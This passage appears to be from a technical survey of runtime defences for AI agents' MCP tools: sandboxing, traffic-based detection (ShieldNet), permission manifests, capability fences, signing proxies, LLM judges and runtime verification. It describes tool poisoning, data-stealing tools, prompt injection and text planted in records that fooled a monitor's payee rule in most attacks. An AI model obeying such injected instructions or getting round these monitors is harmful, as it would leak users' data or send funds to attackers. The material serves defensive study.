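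## Observing and limiting a tool while it runs

Converter B can't copy an invoice without help. Like any program, it has to ask the operating system to open the file and to connect to another computer. These requests are known as system calls. A simplified record of one conversion might look like this:

```
connect   the rate service
open      invoices/march.pdf
connect   an unfamiliar address
```

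An uncompromised converter would produce only the first line. A defender can observe execution, recording what the program does so that software or a person can spot the other two lines, or use confinement, in which the operating system blocks those two actions. Neither method requires interpreting the tool's text, because the studio already knows that converting currency requires a rate service and no invoices.

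An observer may discover the theft after the invoice has gone. Confinement can prevent it, but only if somebody set the right limits.

### Recording what a program does

eBPF can record system calls by running small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses it to intercept an agent's encrypted messages as well as its system calls. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) applies it to tools before anyone relies on them. Its software runs a tool in an isolated container, sends it hostile test inputs, and logs its system calls, file operations and network connections. Like the runtime audits of tool updates, this method finds only behaviour that the tests trigger.

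Someone still has to decide which recorded actions are excessive. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a system that infers from a tool's description and configuration which files it should need, then tests whether the running server accesses any others.

### From network traffic to a verdict

ShieldNet, a detector that Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built, looks only at network traffic. It works in four steps:

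1. A proxy on the user's machine decrypts web traffic while another program captures all the network packets.
2. Software turns the packets into a list of events in time order, such as looking up the rate service's address or opening a connection. It drops background traffic such as package updates.
3. It inserts the decrypted web requests and responses into the list and writes each event as one line of text.
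4. A small language model reads the lines and returns either "benign" or the name of a type of attack.

ShieldNet uses Qwen3-0.6B, further trained on about 6,000 examples. In live use, it checks the latest 100 events each time 50 new ones arrive, and raises an alert if they look malicious.

Yuan and colleagues state that ShieldNet doesn't rely on a tool's inputs and outputs, but an example in their paper shows the user's request and the tool's answer among the events. They appear there because the proxy also decrypts the traffic between the agent and its model. A studio that installed ShieldNet would therefore give it access to the agent's confidential conversations.

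### ShieldNet's test results

To test the detector, the researchers collected real MCP servers and had a coding agent insert malicious scripts into their tools without changing the tool definitions. The scripts used 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The benchmark, SC-Inject-Bench, has 19,961 combinations of server, tool and technique. It covers 109 servers and 984 tools according to the main text, but 122 and 1,105 according to an appendix.

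ShieldNet reached an F1 of 0.998 when judging whole tools, with a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent. On individual recordings of traffic the figures were 0.995 and 0.8 percent. F1 is a poor guide here, because Safe-NID, an existing intrusion detector, scored 0.974 while flagging every harmless tool. If it flagged every malicious tool too, its precision equals the malicious share of the test, p, and

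2p/(1 + p) = 0.974, so p = 0.95.

About 95 percent of the test tools were malicious, so a detector could score well by flagging every tool. The table's last column uses this share to estimate how many malicious tools each method caught.

| Method | What it examines | Harmless tools flagged | F1 | Malicious tools caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | Traffic | 2.2% | 0.998 | over 99% |
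| Safe-NID | Traffic | 100% | 0.974 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | Traffic | 34.4% | 0.908 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | Traffic | 26.7% | 0.838 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tool inputs and outputs | 1.3% | 0.027 | 1% |
| Ramparts | Static scan | 12.4% | 0.172 | 9% |
| Invariant Labs | Static scan | 6.8% | 0.164 | 9% |
| Cisco | Static scan | 0.9% | 0.029 | 1% |

GPT-5.2 caught almost none of the malicious tools when it read their messages, but about three quarters when it read their traffic. The argument about converter B predicts this improvement, because the traffic differed between honest and malicious tools.

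In Hu and colleagues' tests, Cisco's scanner examined the tools' code and caught 80 percent of those that sent out local files. Yuan and colleagues say that existing scanners and monitors rely on descriptions and messages, which the scripts the team inserted did not change. This probably explains most of the difference.

ShieldNet also did well on unfamiliar servers and attacks. On 17 categories of server that the researchers had kept out of training, it flagged 2.6 percent of harmless tools and had an F1 of 0.998. On three unfamiliar attack techniques, its F1 was between 0.949 and 0.982, compared with 0.43 to 0.79 for GPT-5.2. The results on attack techniques are more informative than those on servers, because flagging everything would have scored only about 0.55.

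All these results may share a flaw. Each inserted script also sent a harmless signal, such as a ping to another machine, so that the researchers could confirm that the script had run. They don't report removing this signal from the recordings, and a ping appears in their printed example of an attack. ShieldNet may partly have learned to recognise the signal, which would also help it detect techniques it had never seen. Repeating the test without the signal would show whether this happened.

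If the results hold up, ShieldNet would raise far fewer false alarms than the message monitors. At 200 tool calls a day, its false-positive rate of 0.8 percent means between one and two false alarms a day. If one call in 1,000 were malicious, about 11 percent of alarms would be correct, compared with less than 1 percent for Gemma 4 in the Sentinel tests. Without decrypting the traffic, ShieldNet flagged 89.6 percent of harmless tools, because it often misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as stolen data. Checking the traffic made agents take 21 percent longer.

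ShieldNet can't detect harm that stays on the machine. If converter B deleted the invoices instead of sending them, the traffic would look normal, and only a record of file operations would show the deletion.

### Confining a local server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs. The converter's manifest would list only outgoing network access. When the server first starts, the user narrows this access to particular addresses or folders, so the studio would allow only the rate service. AgentBox, which enforces these limits, runs the server in a container that holds only the approved folders and settings, behind a firewall that blocks every unapproved address.

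The researchers tested AgentBox on a server, much like converter B, that tried to steal a private key used to log in to other computers. Without confinement, the server read the key and sent it out. With its network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When they also withheld the key file, it couldn't read the key. Withholding the file matters because AgentBox's firewall starts only after the server's package has been installed. Code that runs during installation can therefore contact any address, although it can reach only the files already in the container.

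In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBox blocked all the attacks through eight servers and some through a ninth. One of the eight was a map server whose code contacted an unapproved address instead of Google's. The attacks through the other five servers needed no forbidden access. In one, a time server's description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. Converter A's attack works the same way, and confining the converter would not stop it, because the studio's email tool sends the invoices.

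Confinement adds little delay. Bühler and colleagues measured roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond for each operation afterwards. Writing the manifests takes more effort, so they had language models draft them from each server's code. They report that the servers' developers judged 80.9 percent of the drafts correct, but this figure is based on 21 clear answers to 96 requests. In a separate check on 48 servers, 28 drafts exactly matched a manifest written by a person. Most errors in the others were missing permissions, which would stop a legitimate tool from working rather than let a harmful one through.

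*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) can run tools in WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, instead of in a container. The tools get access to one data folder, and their network use is denied or controlled by default. Many existing servers can't run in WebAssembly and need a container or similar sandbox. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends containers for all MCP servers, with files read-only by default, limits on processor and memory use, and no access to the user's stored credentials. Any of these defences can fail if the sandbox software has a flaw. AgentBox, for instance, depends on the container software Docker and on the Linux kernel.

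### Withdrawing tools after an untrusted read

Confinement limits what a tool's code can do. A capability monitor limits which tools the agent can call, and can change the list as the agent works. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a formal model of one. The monitor keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use and allows a call only if the tool is in C. Input from a trusted source, such as the user, can add tools to the set. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set R:

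C becomes C \ R, meaning everything in C that isn't in R.

Suppose the studio asks its agent to summarise a customer's email. At first, C = {inbox, send_email} and R = {send_email}. Once the agent has read the email, C = {inbox}. If the email contains an instruction to send the studio's bank details to a stranger, the model may try to obey, but the monitor blocks the call to send_email. Dongol calls this kind of withdrawal a fence.

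He judges an agent's security by comparing it with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it doesn't let an attacker tell apart any secrets that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. An agent that sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting can pass this test, because the user wanted it to.

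The fence theorem establishes that an agent is relatively secure if R contains every tool that an injected instruction could call and the monitor never gives those tools back. The argument runs as follows:

1. Until the agent reads untrusted text, its model has no injected instruction to obey.
2. The read that brings in the text also removes every tool that such an instruction could use.
3. The monitor refuses each injected call, and the attacker sees no sign of the refusal.
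4. The remaining calls are those in the plan, and the reference agent makes the same ones.

This holds no matter how easily the model is fooled, which testing against known attacks cannot establish. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

The guarantee covers information leaks, not other harmful actions such as deleting a file. It assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, that each injected instruction causes a single call, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model obeys these instructions. The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak under the theorem.

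The assumptions about tools exclude all three bad converters. Every call has to go through the monitor, which rules out converter B because it opens its own connection. The model also leaves out tool poisoning, which is converter A's method. Finally, Dongol excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, because an attacker who ran one could see the request before choosing the answer. This rules out any currency converter, since its reply depends on the amount. The theorem therefore protects the studio from hostile text in a customer's email, but not from a compromised converter.

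A fence can also stop useful work. If the agent has to read a customer's email and then send an invoice, removing the email tool makes the task impossible. Dongol points out that a monitor that refused every call would be relatively secure, so the studio has to check separately that the agent can finish its tasks. The studio could have the agent send the invoice before reading anything untrusted, or restore the email tool only in a fresh session that doesn't contain the customer's text.

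The user could also approve each email. The approval has to cover the exact message, because an injected call could use up an approval for "one email" first. Someone who could time the agent's messages might still learn a little from when the email arrived.

### Checking the tool at each call

In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale describes a verification proxy that sits between the agent's client and the MCP server. It makes three checks at each call:

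- Discovery binding checks that the tool is the one whose specification the agent accepted earlier.
- Endpoint allowlisting compares the server's outgoing connections with a declared list, and stops the tool if it contacts any other address.
- Output validation checks the result against the tool's output schema.

Kale's example is a currency converter that is allowed to contact only one exchange-rate site. If converter B replaced it under the same definition, discovery binding might not detect the change, depending on whether the binding covers the tool's code, but B's connection to a second address would reveal the replacement. The proxy can't see that connection in the MCP messages, so the design needs another component beside the server to monitor the server's network traffic. A firewall that blocks the address in advance is safer than a monitor that stops the tool after it connects, because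 the tool can send a small file in a fraction of a second.

The declared list is part of a specification that comes with the tool's signed attestation. A signature prevents others from changing the list, but a dishonest publisher can put their own address on it. The studio should therefore read the list before accepting it and ask why a converter needs a second address. Kale estimates the delay at less than 10 milliseconds per call but reports no test.

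*SchemaCaps* (2026) provides a working proxy for local servers. When a tool's definition changes, the proxy applies a rule chosen by the user. If the change fails the rule, the proxy hides the tool from the model and refuses calls to it. If the server's identity changes, the proxy suspends all the server's tools. It also checks every call's arguments against the approved input schema and a policy, and keeps a signed log of its decisions. These checks added 0.47 milliseconds per call. Deciding about a changed tool usually took 22 milliseconds, and at most 10.5 seconds. The proxy reads messages but not system calls, so it would also need a sandbox to stop converter B.

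Hiding a tool from a model may not prevent calls to it, because the model can still produce the tool's name, for example after reading it in a hostile email. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) lists only the tools that an agent's role permits, then checks the permission again at each call. Docker's gateway can check the signature on a server's container before running it, log calls, and scan messages for passwords and other secrets. The scan covers only what passes through the gateway, so it too would miss files that B sent over a separate connection.

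### Harm within the permitted limits

Suppose the studio lets its converter read the invoice folder to look up each customer's currency, and the converter's publisher also runs the rate service. The converter could then send an invoice to the one address the studio has approved, and a firewall that checks only addresses would let it through. ShieldNet reads decrypted requests and might detect an invoice in a request that should contain two currency codes, but Yuan and colleagues don't report testing this.

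The studio can prevent the problem by giving the converter no files. The agent can read the invoice itself and pass on only the amount and the currencies, so the converter has little worth stealing. Many other tools need both file and network access. Of the 296 popular servers that Bühler and colleagues analysed, 83.1 percent needed outgoing network access and 74.1 percent needed to read files, so at least 57.2 percent (83.1 + 74.1 − 100) needed both. These figures are approximate because they come from the automatically drafted manifests.

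Limits on files and addresses don't stop converter C, which needs only the rate service to return a false rate.

With a remote converter, the studio can record only its own side of the connection, so it can't see whether the publisher's program stores the amounts or passes them to someone else. Hardware attestation could show which program was running, but the studio would still need to know what that program does with the data. In practice, the studio's main protection is to send as little as possible. The converter needs only the amount and the two currencies (2,400, EUR and USD), so the studio can leave out the customer's name.

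Tools that legitimately need broad access are the hardest to limit. A backup tool has to read every invoice and send a copy to another computer, which is the same behaviour that makes converter B harmful. Its system calls would look alarming even when it was working normally. The studio can restrict the destination to its own storage account, if the sandbox can tell that account from others at the same storage company. It could also encrypt the files before the backup tool reads them, so that a stolen copy would be useless. Encryption wouldn't work for a tool that searches the text of the invoices, because that tool has to read them unencrypted.

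## How layered defences combine the checks

Suppose the studio places three checks between its agent and the converter, and each check misses 20 percent of attacks. If the checks are independent, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

False alarms accumulate instead. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless calls and any one of them can block a call, the share of harmless calls that the studio loses is

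1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3 percent.

At 200 calls a day, that is about 29 blocked calls with nothing wrong with them. The studio could require more than one check to agree before it blocks a call, but then more attacks get through:

| Rule for blocking a call | Attacks missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any check flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two checks flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
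| All three checks flag it | 48.8% | 0.01% |

### Layers that lack the same evidence

Real checks are rarely independent. For two layers, the exact formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If both layers read only messages, converter B gets past the second layer whenever it gets past the first, because its messages are the same as an honest converter's. The last factor is then 1, so the second layer adds no protection.

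Suppose one attack in ten works like converter B and the studio's three checks all read text. Each check can still have an overall miss rate of 20 percent, by missing that entire tenth and one in nine of the other attacks:

0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2.

Together, the three checks miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 0.101, or 10.1 percent.

This is more than twelve times the 0.8 percent expected if the checks were independent, even though each check is as good as before. The rate would stay above 10 percent no matter how many more text-reading checks were added. A single check that uses different evidence, such as a record of the files the converter opens, could bring it much lower.

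Testers can tell little about a combination of layers from each layer's separate miss rate. Three layers that each miss 20 percent of attacks could together miss anywhere from 0 to 20 percent, depending on how much their misses overlap. To measure the overlap, testers have to record which attacks each layer missed. The result holds only for the mix of attacks in the test, and an attacker who learns which kind gets through will use more of that kind.

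### Signing, vetting and heuristics

Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, built a three-layer defence and measured the layers separately and together. In the first layer, the publisher signs the tool definition with RSA and the client verifies the signature. In the second, another language model checks the definition for hidden instructions. The third uses heuristics, which are fixed patterns that flag risky phrases and unusual text. The abstract calls these heuristics runtime guardrails, but the paper's methods apply them to the text of definitions. No layer examines a tool's code or monitors its behaviour when it runs, so they all lack the evidence that would expose converter B.

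In the paper's test procedure, tool definitions pass through all the defences before the agent's model chooses a tool. The paper doesn't give the layers a fixed order.

The researchers tested GPT-4, DeepSeek and a model they call Llama-3.5 in more than 1,800 runs, using eight styles of prompt. They used tool poisoning, rug pulls that change a tool's definition, and "shadowing", in which one tool's definition changes how the agent uses another tool. Converter A would count as shadowing because its description affects the studio's email tool. The table shows the share of calls that each model's setup blocked.

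| Scenario | GPT-4 | DeepSeek | Llama-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Rug pull | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| Shadowing | 85% | 97% | 75% |
| Harmless tool | 10% | 5% | 3% |

It is unclear which of the layers were active for these figures. A separate test, with GPT-4 and tool poisoning only, measured what each layer contributed:

| Active defence | Attacks blocked | Average time |
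|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 4.83 s |
| Signing | 47.0% | 5.07 s |
| Heuristics | 51.5% | 5.47 s |
| Vetting by a second model | 63.6% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 6.45 s |

Vetting made the largest difference. All three layers together blocked 8.6 percentage points more of the attacks than vetting alone, but still let through more than a quarter.

The combined figure is close to what independent layers would give. Without defences, 58.8 percent of the attacks got through. Multiplying this by the fraction that remained under each layer gives

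58.8 × (53.0/58.8) × (48.5/58.8) × (36.4/58.8) = 27.1 percent,

which would mean blocking 72.9 percent. That agreement doesn't establish independence, because Jamshidi and colleagues don't report which attacks each layer stopped.

The result for signing is also hard to explain. A signature check should block every poisoned definition that lacks a valid signature and none that the attacker signed properly. A gain of 5.8 points fits neither case unless the test mixed the two, and it may only reflect variation in GPT-4's behaviour between runs. The added times also suggest such variation, because they are longer than the checks should need. Signing added 0.24 seconds, whereas a fresh check in AttestMCP took about 8 milliseconds, and matching text against fixed patterns should take far less than the 0.64 seconds measured for the heuristics.

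The paper reports contradictory false-positive rates. In one table, the models block 3 to 10 percent of calls to harmless tools, while another table gives a false-positive rate of 91 to 97 percent. The lower figures are much more plausible, because the second table's formula subtracts the blocked share from one and so appears to give the share of harmless calls that got through.

Two further tests suggest the defence would do worse against a determined attacker. When the researchers searched automatically for prompts that favoured the malicious tool, GPT-4's block rate for tool poisoning fell from 60 to 45 percent. In a case study, they asked an agent to email a manager, giving it a harmless email tool and a malicious one. With all three layers active, the agent still chose the malicious tool in 7 to 12 percent of runs, depending on the prompt style.

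### Fixed rules first, then a judge

Suppose the studio signs its finished invoices. If the agent can read the private key, an attacker can use hostile text to trick it into revealing the key. A hardware keystore prevents this by holding the key in a chip or separate device that signs data on request but never releases the key. A manipulated agent can still ask the keystore to sign the wrong document. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a component with authority uses it on an attacker's behalf.

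Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, put several checks between an agent and its keystore:

1. Only a registered agent can open a session. The system stores the user's exact request in the session before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't change it.
2. Fixed rules check that the agent may use this signing tool and hasn't used up its quota of signatures. If the user approved a particular document in advance, the rules also compare its hash with the hash of the document that the agent wants to sign.
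3. An LLM judge compares the user's request with a short list of typed facts about the action, including the tool's name, the file's name and size, and the first part of its hash. It sees neither the document nor the agent's explanation. It answers "approve", "block" or "unsure".
4. If the judge answers "block", the request ends there. A person decides if the judge is unsure, if the session includes outside content, or if nobody approved a document in advance. If the person doesn't answer in time, the system refuses.
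5. The keystore signs the document.

Giving the judge typed facts prevents an attacker from sending it a paragraph of prose. It doesn't make the facts trustworthy, because a manipulated agent chooses the file and therefore the file name the judge sees.

In the main test, three open models read files with prompt injections, which contained instructions for the agent either to sign a different document or to hand over a private key. Of 144 attacks, 26 (18.1 percent) succeeded without the checks and none succeeded with them, so the true success rate with the checks is probably below 2.6 percent. The agents also completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted.

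This result came mainly from the hash comparison, which stopped the agent from signing a substitute document, and from the protected system having no key file for the agent to hand over. The LLM judge contributed little. The researchers also wrote three poisoned tool definitions that redirected signatures to another file. When the user had approved a document in advance, the hash comparison again stopped every attempt.

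In many tasks, the user can't approve actions in advance. If the user asks the agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing, nobody knows beforehand which documents to approve. In tests of such tasks with the checks off, the poisoned definitions succeeded in 87 percent of trials with one model and 100 percent with another. With the checks on, none succeeded. The judge still approved every signing request, but the system then sent the requests to a person, which stopped the attacks.

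No person reviewed the requests in the test. Requests from attacks were left to expire, which counted as refusals, and harmless ones were approved automatically, so the results assume a reviewer who never makes a mistake. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous requests. With reviewers like them, about 75 percent of the attacks on the first model would still succeed.

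Sambrook and Sovio also tested the judge alone, on requests that named the document to sign. It blocked all 60 attempts to substitute another document in one version of the test and none of 60 in a harder version. They describe the judge as "never load-bearing", meaning that the system's guarantees would hold without it. The judge is useful because it stops some obvious attacks before they reach a person, who is then interrupted less often.

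The judge also causes nearly all the delay. A signature took about 10 milliseconds without it and 1,069 with it. When 20 agents requested signatures at once, the average wait was 168 milliseconds under the fixed rules and 23.6 seconds with the judge, because a single copy of the judge handled the requests one at a time.

Committing to something before the agent reads untrusted text is useful for more than signatures. The studio could commit to the customer's email address before it loads the converter's definition, and the host could then refuse to send the invoice anywhere else. This would stop converter A but not converter C, because the studio can't commit to a dollar amount that it needs the converter to calculate.

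### Signed requirements and a check in code

A user's request often contains requirements that software could check, such as "send the invoice only to this customer" or "ask me before billing more than 3,000 dollars". In a system with several agents, one agent reads the request and passes instructions to the others, so a requirement can get lost or altered on the way. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signing the requirements prevents this.

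In their system, the first agent extracts each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, together with a condition that code can evaluate. Ordinary software drops any quotation that doesn't appear in the request, then signs the list. (The researchers call this list a manifest, but it contains requirements instead of software components.) Two worker agents propose parts of a decision, and a final agent combines them. Code then verifies the signature and tests the decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the final agent gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

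The main experiment used the open model Qwen3-8B on 48 invented business tasks. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

| Situation | Structured text, no check | Structured text, LLM checker | Unsigned list, code check | Signed list, code check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Someone alters a requirement in transit | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
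| A tool result claims that the user changed a requirement | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| The final agent receives text that makes a requirement optional | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A hostile line enters the request before signing | 79.2% | Not tested | 41.7% | 37.5% |

The signature made a clear difference only when someone altered the list in transit. Without a signature, the code enforced the attacker's version. Against false tool results, the code check gave the same protection with or without a signature, because nobody had altered the list.

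Despite this protection against tampering, an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work. When someone altered the list, the signed system refused to act in 97.9 percent of runs and completed none of the tasks.

To compare code with an LLM checker fairly, the researchers gave both the same decisions and the same list. The code caught 48 of the 61 decisions that broke a requirement (78.7 percent) and raised fewer false alarms than the LLM checker, which caught 36 (59.0 percent). The code's misses came from lists that the first agent had extracted wrongly. When the researchers supplied correct lists, the signed system never carried out a decision that broke a requirement in the first four situations in the table.

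The advantage over unchecked text was smaller with more reliable models. Without an attack, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8 percent of runs with structured text alone and in 11.1 percent with the signed list. The rate was higher with the signed list because the code enforced requirements that the model had extracted wrongly. Google's gemma-4-12b showed the same pattern, with rates of 8.3 and 16.7 percent. The signature still stopped every alteration in transit with both models.

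A hostile line that arrived before signing was much more damaging to these two models, raising the signed system's rate from 11.1 to 63.9 percent with gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7 to 97.2 percent with gemma-4-12b. With all three models, every failure involved a list that was already wrong when the software signed it.

Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. One tests whether the list covers every sentence in the request that contains a word such as "must". When applied to the stored records, the checks blocked every failure caused by the hostile line, but they also refused 45.8 percent of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2 percent with gemma-4-12b and 11.1 percent with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers treat the result as a best case because they had based some of the checks on the same attack texts.

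Nobody has yet tried these extra checks in a running system, but the other figures above come from live runs. Those runs used a keyed hash with one shared key. The researchers later re-signed the stored lists with a separate key for each agent and got the same verdict in all 832 checks. They planned to test a larger Qwen model but never did, and they discuss authenticated connections between agents without testing them.

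### Protecting the monitor's own record

A monitor that uses a session's history has to trust its record of that history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker can write into that record. Runtime verification means checking a sequence of events against rules written in formal logic. The researchers applied their rules to recorded sessions from existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo, without running any agents.

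The simplest rules flag any risky type of action, such as a payment, that wasn't approved beforehand. The benchmark AgentDojo never records approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action in it. They caught 70.1 percent of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless sessions.

A more precise rule for payments uses the history:

for every payee p, transfer(p) requires an earlier known_payee(p).

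A payee counts as known if it appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. In the banking sessions, this rule reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 harmless sessions, while detection fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

The researchers then planted text in the records that made the attacker's account look like a known payee. This defeated the rule in 94 percent of the 403 attacks it had flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99 percent of 203 cases.

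The fix was to tie each known payee to its source. The monitor now accepts a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent itself made. None of the planted texts worked against the new rule, and the monitor flagged the same number of attacks and harmless sessions as before. This form of authentication involves no cryptography, since the monitor only matches payee names to lookup results.

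The weak and strong rules performed identically on ordinary records, so a test without an attacker would have given no reason to prefer either. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule can't help if the tool that answers the lookup is itself compromised. If the studio's agent looks up a customer's email address in a malicious address book, the false address comes back as the answer to a genuine request.

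### Defences that assume honest tools

Many defences against prompt injection rest on this assumption because they focus on hostile text that passes through an uncompromised tool. Among those Chen and colleagues describe, CaMeL keeps untrusted data from influencing the agent's plan, FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and Progent restricts which tools the agent may use. All three govern the agent's calls, but after one permitted call, Converter B's code opens the invoice folder without going through the agent. Dongol's fence doesn't prevent this either.

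The systems in this section also rely on uncompromised components. The keystore design assumes that an attacker hasn't taken over the operating system or the program that applies the rules. The signed requirements depend on the software that signs and checks them. Neither design can detect a false exchange rate, because both compare an action with the user's request. An invoice based on the false rate of 1.127 can meet every stated requirement.

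### Four bad tools and eleven checks

The table shows how converters A, B and C and an impersonator fare against the main checks, assuming each converter runs as a local server. The impersonator has copied the honest converter's definition and has so far behaved perfectly. If it starts to steal files or return false rates, the column for B or C also applies.

"Caught" means that the check always stops the problem if the studio has set up the check as described. "Conditional" means that the outcome depends on the stated circumstance or on a model's or reviewer's estimate.

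| Check | Converter A | Converter B | Converter C | Impersonator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, against the expected publisher's key | Conditional: an outsider changed the signed definition | Conditional: an outsider changed the signed package | Conditional: an outsider changed the signed package | Caught |
| Hash of the approved definition | Conditional: the change came after approval | Missed | Missed | Missed |
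| Hash of the approved files and libraries | Conditional: the change came after approval | Conditional: the change came after approval | Conditional: the change came after approval and is in the code | Conditional: it replaces an approved tool |
| LLM judge reading the definition | Conditional: the judge recognises the instruction | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Review of the code | Conditional: the reviewer also reads the definition | Conditional: the code is readable | Conditional: the fault is in the code | Missed |
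| Comparison with recorded responses | Missed | Missed | Conditional: past rates also change, and the record is honest | Missed |
| LLM judge reading the agent's actions | Conditional: the judge questions the extra recipient | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Fixed rule that allows only the customer's address | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Monitoring of files and network traffic | Missed | Conditional: the alert may follow the theft | Conditional: the record includes the rate service's data | Missed |
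| Confinement, with no files and only the rate service | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Comparison with an independent rate | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Each bad tool has one check that catches it unconditionally, and that check is different for each tool. If the converter were remote, the studio could not hash its files, review its code or confine it, and could monitor only its own side of the connection.

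The four reliable checks are narrow, and someone has to prepare them. A studio can fix one customer's address and find a second exchange rate, but it can't write a rule in advance for everything an agent with 50 tools might do. LLM judges are most useful for actions that no rule covers.

### Who decides when layers disagree

Two checks can give different results without contradicting each other. Suppose the converter's files match the approved hash, but an LLM judge flags its description. The match shows only that the files have not changed since they were approved. The description may contain a problem that the studio missed during approval, so the matching hash is no reason to dismiss the warning.

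A judge's approval shouldn't override a failed exact check. If a tool's signature doesn't match the expected publisher's key, the tool's description can't change that, and an attacker may have written the description to persuade the judge. The host can block the tool without asking anyone. A changed hash should instead lead to a review of the new version, as with any update.

Designers also have to decide what a judge's verdict can do when every exact check passes. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, the judge can refuse a request, but its approval can't replace a decision that the rules reserve for a person. A manipulated judge could block useful work or fail to stop an attack, but it couldn't authorise anything the rules forbid.

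The remaining calls go to a person, so the host has to limit the number of questions. If a judge wrongly flagged 5 percent of the studio's 200 daily calls, the person would get ten questions a day. If only 20 of the 200 calls do something the studio can't undo, such as sending an email, the host could ask about flagged calls in that group and log the other flagged calls. The person would then get about one question a day. Each question should show the exact recipient, attachment and amount, along with each check's verdict, rather than a summary by the agent, whose model could have been manipulated.

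The host can save the invoice as a draft while a person decides which of two conflicting exchange rates to use, and the invoice stays a draft if nobody answers.
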